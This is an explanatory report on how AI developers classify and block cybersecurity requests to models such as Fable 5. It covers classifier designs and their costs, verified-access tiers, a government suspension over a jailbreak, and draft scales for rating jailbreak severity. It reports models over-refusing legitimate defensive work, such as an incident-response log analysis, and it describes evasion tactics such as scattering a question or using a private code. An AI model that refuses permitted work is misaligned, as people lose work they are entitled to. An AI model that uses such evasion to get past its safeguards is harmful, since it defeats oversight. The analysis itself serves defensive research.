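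Anthropic published its policy for Fable 5 in July 2026. It trains the model's classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | What belongs in it | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Work that helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware; hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Dangerous work that security professionals also do every day | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
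| Low-risk dual use | Work that tends towards defence | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Work with little or no chance of abuse | Fixing known flaws; incident response; taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Finding flaws appears in two rows because Anthropic judges its risk by what other models can do. If many available models could find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix it too, since defenders gain more than attackers from learning about it. If only Fable 5 could find it, Anthropic wants the classifiers to intervene. The same request can therefore move from high risk to low risk when a competitor releases a better model.

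The policy covers only part of what criminals do. For example, it excludes fraud that involves no malware. Anthropic leaves some of these neighbouring topics to other classifiers and doesn't consider others harmful.

### The safety margin

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which blocking starts. Suppose a plainly harmful request scores 90 out of 100, and an attacker's disguise lowers that to 60. With a threshold of 80, the classifier will miss the disguised request. With a threshold of 50, it will catch the request but also block an honest programmer whose question scores 55.

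Anthropic calls the extra band of blocked requests a safety margin, and it knows that most requests in the band are harmless. The margin catches harmful requests whose risk the classifier has underestimated, and a weak jailbreak may unlock only something harmless as a result. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

Anthropic went further in biology and blocked almost every question at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. Users could now ask about symptoms and lab results, but not about virology, toxicology or the design of molecules. Most of the earlier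 blocks apparently resulted from the early launch and weren't necessary for protection. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to dangerous requests, but it didn't publish a detection rate.

The cyber classifiers became stricter over the same summer. After Amazon researchers reported the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

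### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the software usually passes it to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The hand-over makes a wide safety margin more tolerable, because an honest user often still gets a usable answer. But it withholds only what Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report, so the difference was small in that case.

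Anthropic initially hid its safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. Its explanation, which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, was that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic then called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. Users who get a poor answer need to know whether a safeguard caused it, or they may wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task.

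### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that it generates from a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of that design. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a question through a long, innocent text so that the prompt classifier doesn't recognise it, or ask for the answer in a private code. Suppose the reader in the library tells the assistant to call each character by the name of a flower, and the assistant replies that the tulip took the necklace. A classifier that checks only the answer can't detect that this gives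 away the ending.

Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the question together with the answer as the model writes it. It can connect the tulip with the gardener. It also often catches scattered questions, because the model has to reassemble the pieces to answer. But it took 50% more compute to run than the pair, since a larger classifier now had to read every answer.

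The researchers reduced the computation needed by checking requests in two stages. A lightweight check covers all traffic, and only the exchanges it flags go to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a closer look, not a refusal.

In the final system, the cheap check is a linear probe, which reuses the hidden states that the main model has already calculated. If h is the list of numbers in those states, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

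p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. For one open model, a probe of this kind would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training a probe to detect harm while an answer is being generated is hard because the label applies to the whole exchange, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight during training to the places the probe scored highest for harm, so that it could still give a harmless opening a low score. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to stop one odd word from triggering it. When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines the probe's raw score with a separate classifier's, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight.

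The table shows results for four designs. A bypass counts as serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, with the older pair as 100 | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
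| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing. The evidence on robustness is thinner, because testers found only 13, two, five and one serious bypasses in the four designs respectively. If the final design were as weak as the oldest, its 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Expert testers outside the main programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

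Anthropic measured the 0.05% on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using classifiers for weapons of mass destruction. Few people have ordinary reasons to ask about such weapons. Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity, where honest professionals routinely ask questions that look dangerous, so even a good classifier may block far more honest questions.

### One hundred attacks in a million requests

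Classifiers have the same problem with rare attacks as the monitors that look for split tasks. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 malicious requests and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one in 100 of the requests it blocks are malicious.

Better detection would catch at most one more attack, while reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would prevent about 9,000 harmless requests from being flagged.

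The effect of adding a second classifier depends on how the developer combines it with the first. The table assumes that both have the same accuracy and, except in the third row, that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Attacks stopped | Innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 99 | 9,999 |
| Block if both classifiers flag the request | 98 | 100 |
| Block if both flag it, but the second repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 2,000 |
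| Block if either flags it | Almost 100 | 19,898 |

Requiring both flags lets one more attack through but avoids blocking nearly 9,900 innocent requests. It also takes little extra compute, because the second classifier reads only the 10,098 requests that the first one flagged. Blocking on either flag catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests. Separate layers often work this way in practice, since a request has to get past both the classifier and the model's own refusal training, so each new layer adds its own false positives.

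The third row is more realistic than the second because two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. An innocent question about how a computer virus spreads, for example, may look suspicious to any classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason to combine a probe with a classifier. But they measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so it doesn't establish how much the combination reduces false alarms on innocent requests.

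### Defenders whose work looks like attack

The 1% false positive rate is an average, and the classifier blocks some groups more often than others. Suppose security professionals send 10,000 of the innocent requests, and those requests account for 6,000 of the 9,999 false alarms. The classifier then blocks 60% of the professionals' innocent requests and about 0.4% of everybody else's. A developer who looked only at the average would think the classifier was working well.

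Opus 5.5 has also refused safe security requests, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

Safeguards can hinder defenders most during an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 break-in at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over a weekend, an autonomous system of AI agents got into several of its internal clusters. To reconstruct what had happened, the security team wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the team first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests.

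The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Fortune, 2026). They ran it on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. They also kept the attackers' data, including stolen credentials, inside the company.

Anthropic lists both incident response and log analysis as benign, so a block of this kind would count as a mistake under its policy, though Hugging Face hasn't named the providers whose models refused. The mistake is understandable, because an attack log contains much of the same text as a request to carry out an attack. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model that can run on their own machines before an incident. A small hospital may not have the machines or staff to do this.

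### Access for verified users

Developers have responded by relaxing safeguards for people whose identity they have checked. OpenAI started a pilot in February, which it described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was putting less emphasis on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

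Anthropic began more cautiously. Project Glasswing gives selected partners its Mythos models for defensive work, and in April only about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview. By June the number had grown to more than 200 companies and governments. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations lobbied for access behind the scenes during those two months.

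OpenAI and Anthropic now sort applicants into tiers. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as studying malware, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for authorised penetration testing. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly separates Defense Access from Red Team Access. It also has a third tier for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews that tier with the US government. Approval doesn't remove every safeguard in either programme, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked by mistake.

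In the invented example, suppose verified accounts make 80% of the professionals' requests and the safeguards on those accounts no longer react to legitimate work. That removes 4,800 of the 9,999 false alarms. Professionals without verified accounts still have 60% of their requests blocked, and they are likely to be students, hobbyists and people at small firms.

The entry requirements make that exclusion likely. Individuals can't apply for either company's offensive testing tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply to Anthropic, but it needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but says reviews are taking longer. Daybreak Blue members still face the standard safeguards on some of OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.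 Money is another barrier. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to organisations that work on open-source software security.

A verified account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to sign in with a physical security key or a similar method and disables their passwords. Anthropic makes members replace API keys at least every seven days, and Defense Access bans long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. Under these rules, the keys that GTG-50020 stole would have worked for a much shorter time. The rules offer less protection against an intruder who takes control of a verified employee's computer while she is signed in.

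A dishonest employee can misuse an organisation's access without stealing credentials. For its offensive tiers, Anthropic requires background checks and limits the number of users to 75 or 25, depending on the tier. An in-house testing team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. However, organisations largely vouch for such controls themselves, so an employer may pass on a tester's lie about a job in good faith.

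Anthropic therefore also keeps records of what members do, with some exemptions. These records help catch insiders, but keeping them conflicts with what Hugging Face liked about running its own model, which was that no credentials left the company. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control.

### Does restricting one model achieve anything?

Hugging Face's team got round a refusal by switching to another model, and an attacker can do the same. Some people conclude that restricting any single model is futile. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

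1. An attacker whom one model refuses can take his request to another.
2. At least one other model will answer it.
3. That model will help him as much as the restricted one would have.
4. The restriction therefore prevents no harm.
5. It does burden honest users.
6. A safeguard that burdens honest users and prevents no harm isn't worth having.

The fifth step is plainly true, and few people would dispute the sixth. The second is true of any task that an open-weight model can do, because people who download the model can remove its safeguards. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether freely available models are as capable as the restricted ones.

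In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, as measured by an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

General ability is only a rough guide to skill at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where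 a complete attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks, and the simulations have no active defenders. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximise their performance. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

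The gap is a matter of months on every figure, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether it is closing. The third premise is therefore false for the abilities of the newest restricted models, though it holds for much of what restricted models could do a year ago. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

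Even if the third premise were true, the fourth step would follow only if every attacker switched models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 attackers would have succeeded with the restricted model. When it refuses, 30 give up and 70 switch to an open-weight model, where half of them succeed. The restriction has then prevented 65 attacks. Once the open-weight model is as capable as the restricted one, all 70 succeed, but the restriction still prevents 30 attacks. The share who give up is the hardest number to estimate. It is probably high among opportunists and close to zero for a state service.

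An attacker who switches to an open-weight model gets a less capable one and may need time and skill to set it up, but may pay less to run it. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models.

The delay that restrictions create is a better argument for them, provided that defenders use the time. AISI describes this lag as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. For example, a software company could use Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws that no open-weight model can yet find.

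However, a fix protects users only after they install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. A company that takes weeks to send out an update may therefore lose much of the time the restriction gave it.

People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit more when a capable model becomes freely available. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That seems right for the hospital, though Hugging Face's own team did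 adapt quickly. If the organisations at risk are slow to adapt, a few months' delay before such a model is freely available helps them but may not be long enough.

The futility argument also has a problem: if every developer accepted it, each could cite the others as a reason for removing its own restrictions, and the second premise would become true of the most capable models too. Attackers who use a company's servers also leave records that investigators can search, whereas those who run their own copy of a model leave the developer no such records.

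The argument works best against restrictions on tasks that other models can already do. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it allows Fable 5 to look for flaws that competing models can find. Its response to the Amazon report is harder to justify by that standard, because every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Blocking the technique therefore withheld very little from attackers and interrupted a larger number of honest programmers. Anthropic could reply that a technique which reaches only the safety margin today might be a step towards a more serious one. That would be a reason to block it temporarily while engineers investigate, but a permanent block would need evidence that the technique leads to something other models can't do.

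## How serious a bypass is

The stricter classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report interrupts honest programmers. Whether those interruptions are justified depends on how serious the reported bypass was. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about its severity in June 2026, and the industry had no accepted scale for settling the disagreement.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, the order required Anthropic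 to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and by then Anthropic had trained the new classifier. Fable 5 returned the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that it had additional limitations to address the government's concerns.

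### Two readings of the Amazon report

According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber article for security practitioners, the government was concerned that a frontier model is a national security risk in the wrong hands if users can trick it into offensive cyber work.

There is a good argument for acting quickly on that concern. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards keep that ability from the public. Amazon's researchers had shown one way to bypass them, and officials could not rule out on 12 June that it would lead to something worse.

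Let q be the probability that the technique unlocks the full ability, H the harm this would cause each day, and C the daily cost of suspending the model. A suspension is worthwhile while

qH > C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that q is 5%, H is 100 and C is 2. The suspension then prevents 5 units of harm a day on average, which outweighs its downside of 2. If tests lower q to 0.5%, the expected harm drops to 0.5 and the suspension should end. A short suspension can therefore be right even if the bypass later turns out to be harmless.

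This reasoning works less well for Mythos 5. Its few trusted users already had fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was little evidence of the risk of letting them keep using Mythos 5. Cutting off their access also took a defensive tool away from the people most likely to use it well.

Anthropic denied that the technique led to anything dangerous. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that company officials told the administration that the bypass was relatively simple, that other models could achieve the same result and that it did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Anthropic's later tests supported the claim about other models. Models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce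 the exploit demonstration.

Some outsiders agreed. Axios quotes a critic who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the research, and Resilient Cyber mentions that security specialist Katie Moussouris discussed the matter on a podcast after reviewing parts of the report.

Everyone directly involved had an interest in how serious the bypass was judged to be. Anthropic could not sell its best models during the suspension, and it ran the comparison with weaker models itself. The government had taken a drastic step that would look unjustified if the bypass was trivial. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service but also develops its own models, so it had reasons to favour either conclusion. CAISI's assessment is the most useful because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested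 both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic calls a bypass minor if it unlocks only behaviour within the safety margin or, sometimes, ambiguous behaviour just beyond it. In the library example, a reader might coax the assistant into naming the detective's home town, which the classifier blocks only because the question is close to the plot. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, such as revealing the ending of a single novel. A universal bypass unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, such as revealing the ending of any novel in the library.

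Anthropic classed every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor and said nobody had yet found a universal one. A month later, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced the results of 1,500 attacks on each of four models. FAR.AI counts a bypass as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. It found no universal bypasses on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 on Grok 4.5.

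Such counts depend on where researchers set the threshold. A bypass that obtained detailed answers to six of eight questions would be serious by Cunningham and colleagues' standard but not universal by FAR.AI's. A count of zero can also become outdated. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal bypass has since got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

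Breadth alone is also a poor measure of danger. A universal bypass of an old, weak model may give attackers nothing they lack, while a narrow bypass of a very capable one might reveal a single unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic rates narrow harmful bypasses as typically low to moderate in severity. AI Frontiers argues that they are still dangerous in high-risk domains, citing the shutdown of Fable 5. The shutdown shows how much a narrow bypass can hurt a developer and its customers, but not that attackers gained anything.

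### Two scales with four scores each

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale developed with Glasswing partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two strikingly similar. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped write the Forum's framework.

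| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | From 0 for no gain to 4 for expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused | From 0 for no gain to 3 for a model that attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
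| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | 0 if a highly skilled person has to steer the model; 3 if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it is public or obvious | 0 if it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |
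| Final rating | Five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

Both frameworks add up the scores. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Its examples range from a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) to a database attack found in common tutorials (CJS-0), according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

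Anthropic separates skill in hacking from skill in prompting. A bypass may need only one simple prompt, which gives it a high score for ease of use. But if it produces a hundred supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, an expert has to find those two, so the capability gain is lower. Another bypass might take weeks of careful prompting but produce a finished attack that even an expert would struggle to write.

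In Anthropic's draft, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, and the bypass is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known it is. The Forum also treats gain as the most important score. Tom's Hardware describes gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which presumably means that it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating.

For example, a user might trick a model into helping to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the bypass provides no gain unless the model can produce a better attack than the ones on sale. The Forum stresses that a bypass that scores zero can still be harmful, but the score means that the developer should handle it through ordinary measures, such as the platform's policies and existing security ratings.

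Neither scale is ready to use as a standard. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. Kumari reports that the Forum will also test it against different jailbreaks.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

The public descriptions allow a rough score on the Forum's scale. Amazon's technique worked on several vulnerabilities but seems to have stayed within one kind of work, so it might score 1 for scope. Anthropic called it relatively simple, which suggests a 2 for ease of deployment. It might also score 2 for ease of discovery, because other people could probably have found something so simple but couldn't yet look it up.

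If existing models could do the same work equally well, the capability gain is 0 and the other three scores don't matter. If the technique gave attackers anything new, the gain is at least 1 and the four scores add up to at least 6 out of 12. Raising the gain to 3 would bring the total only to 8. The step from 0 to 1 changes the result far more than the next two steps together, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that first step.

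The published evidence favours a 0 for the outputs in the report but doesn't rule out a 1. Anthropic doesn't say how it prompted the weaker models, and a model finds a flaw more easily when the tester points it at the right piece of code. It also doesn't say how many false alarms each model produced. If Fable 5 produced five and Opus 4.8 produced a hundred, Fable 5 would save an attacker a great deal of checking, even though both found the same vulnerabilities.

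The outputs that Amazon's researchers obtained may also understate what their technique can do. Weaker models might find every flaw in the report even if the same prompt would have led Fable 5 to harder ones in other software. Anthropic says that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models. CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards is consistent with that claim, but a direct test would be to try the technique on flaws that weaker models are known to miss.

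Discoverability is hard to score on Anthropic's scale. A technique gets full marks if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public, and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The Amazon technique was apparently simple and came from researchers at a partner company, so it could arguably get either score. The higher score seems safer for a simple technique, since others could find it even if Amazon kept it confidential.

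### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how timing affects the severity of a bypass. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component that a vast number of programs use for logging. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw just before then, when no other tool or model could, attackers would have gained a great deal, so the bypass would have been severe. If a user tricks a model into finding the same flaw today, the severity is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

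The model's output is the same in both cases. If A is the ability that the bypass unlocks and T(t) is what attackers can do with other tools at time t, the gain is

G(t) = max(0, A − T(t))

As T rises, G falls to zero even if nobody repairs the bypass. This suits a developer deciding what to fix this week, because engineers who are blocking requests for Log4Shell have less time for flaws that no scanner detects. It also reflects how security work changes. The Frontier Model Forum expects that some of today's advanced capabilities may become common defensive practice.

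But every score needs a date because, as Tom's Hardware points out, a zero in 2026 won't mean the same thing as a zero in 2028. A moving baseline allows the "risk creep" the Forum has warned about, since a developer could truthfully report two years without a severe bypass while its bypasses unlocked increasingly dangerous abilities.

Developers could score the gain from a bypass twice, once against the tools available now and once against those available at a fixed date. In 2028, for example, a bypass might score 0 against current tools and 3 against those of 2026. Engineers could use the current score to decide how urgently to act, and governments could use the fixed one to help judge whether the total danger was growing.

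### Who decides what attackers can already do

Someone has to judge which tools count towards the current baseline. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. Both scales now use a baseline that changes with the available tools, so developers have to decide who has access to a tool and how well it must perform to count.

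A company can lower the severity score of its next bypass by releasing a capable model, because the release raises the baseline for comparison. Five of the eight models that Anthropic names as able to reproduce the exploit demonstration are its own. Counting them is reasonable because they were publicly available, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of a baseline it helps to set.

Competitors' weak safeguards have the same effect. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal bypass cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with more than $14,200 on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where its search found none. If Grok's abilities count as available to anyone with $58, a bypass of Fable 5 that unlocks no more than Grok can do scores 0. That score correctly measures what the attacker gains, but it lets the least careful developer set the baseline for everybody and gives a company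 with stronger safeguards little credit for them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security across the industry depends greatly on the weakest frontier models attackers can reach.

Independent experts might also disagree about the gain. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help in one type of attack. They gave estimates before and after discussing the disputed points, and some were much more confident than others. Saebo and colleagues' experts agreed on their scores only 52.5% of the time. If two raters agreed that often on each of the Forum's four scores, and their disagreements were independent, they would give the same four scores about 8% of the time. Their totals would match more often, but even a small disagreement about gain matters if one rater gives 0 and the other gives 1.

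Developers can avoid the question altogether by scoring how far a technique reaches. 0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting weaknesses in AI models, does this in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Let V be the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects to which the technique adapts, and F the fidelity of the output. The score out of 10 is

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

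Suppose a technique gets every model from every vendor to recite one tutorial example perfectly, but adapts to no other subject. V, M and F are 1 and R is 0, so it scores 7.0. Another technique, which also adapts to no other subject, works on one model out of ten, from one vendor out of five, and perfectly reveals a flaw that no other tool can find. It scores 3.65. The formula helps decide which developers to warn, because a technique that works everywhere needs many repairs, but it would badly mislead an official trying to decide which bypass endangers the public.

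### Small bypasses that add up

A bypass that adds nothing by itself may matter when an attacker combines it with others. Suppose one technique gets a model to find a flaw, another gets it to write an exploit, and a third gets it to move through a network. If weaker models can do each task, all three techniques score 0 for gain. But an attacker who combines them may get a capable model to carry out the whole attack, which weaker models might not be able to finish.

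Small differences in reliability grow over a long attack. The attack on AISI's simulated company network has 32 steps. If the steps were independent and a model couldn't go back and correct mistakes, one that got each step right 90% of the time would complete the attack in about 3% of attempts, while one that got each step right 98% of the time would complete it in about 52%. A single-step test would show a gap of only eight percentage points between them. AISI saw a milder version of this effect in GLM-5.2, which was further behind the closed models on the long attack than on short tasks.

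Anthropic's draft partly accounts for bypasses that are used in combination. The total of its four scores sets a minimum level, which a reviewer may raise if the bypass combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk, if one output is severe enough by itself, or if no repair is likely soon. But the draft is unclear about whether a reviewer can raise the level of a bypass whose scoring stopped at zero. The rule should allow this, because combined attacks are likely to include such bypasses.

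For the same reason, developers should keep a record of CJS-0 findings and occasionally test them together. Developers needn't block every one, because that would cause false alarms.

The Amazon finding isn't a strong example of this danger. Anthropic says that the bypass allowed only one borderline behaviour, so an attacker would still have needed ways past the safeguards on the remaining steps. Because an attacker might have these, there is reason to test the technique alongside other known bypasses before closing the case.

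### When adding scores makes sense

Adding scores looks crude, but it can be a reasonable way to estimate risk. Suppose the risk R of a bypass is the product of the extra harm per attack G, the number of tasks it works on B, the share of attackers able to use it W, and the share who know about it D:

R = G × B × W × D

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log R = log G + log B + log W + log D

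If each point on an axis multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, adding the points gives the logarithm of the risk, apart from a constant. That fits Anthropic's intention that each level should be several times more serious than the last. It also justifies the rule about zero gain, because if G is zero, the product is zero, and no number of points on the other axes should make up for it.

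A point on the Forum's scale doesn't represent the same amount of change on every axis. Raising ease of discovery from 0 to 3 could mean that a technique spreads from one research team to everyone with an internet connection, perhaps a millionfold increase in the number of people who know it. Raising scope from 0 to 3 could mean only that the technique works on two unrelated kinds of attack instead of one.

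A plain sum can also rank bypasses in a debatable order. A widely known bypass that gives novices a little help with almost anything could score 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other axes, for a total of 10. A narrow, difficult and secret bypass that gives a skilled group a major new ability might score 3 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other axes, for a total of 6. A small business worried about common fraud might accept that order, but a power grid operator probably wouldn't. This is presumably why the Forum gives capability gain extra influence over the final rating. Developers should publish the four scores along with the total.

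A bypass can also become easy to discover overnight. A secret technique gets a low score until someone posts it online, and the developer then has no time left to prepare. A developer could also score the technique as if it were already public, and use that higher score to decide how soon to start on a repair.

### What two decades of CVSS teach

Software companies have faced a similar problem for years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each software flaw from 0 to 10, so that vendors, security teams and regulators can discuss its severity in the same terms. Anthropic's proposal cites CVSS as a model.

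According to Resilient Cyber, CVSS has worked well as a common language but badly for setting priorities, because it measures theoretical severity, not whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The article cites research published by the ACM in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government used the scores for years to set repair deadlines, but has since replaced that approach with SSVC, a decision framework that considers more of the circumstances.

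Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can let an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. But it doesn't account for what the affected machine is used for, such as whether a hospital relies on it in intensive care or in the canteen.
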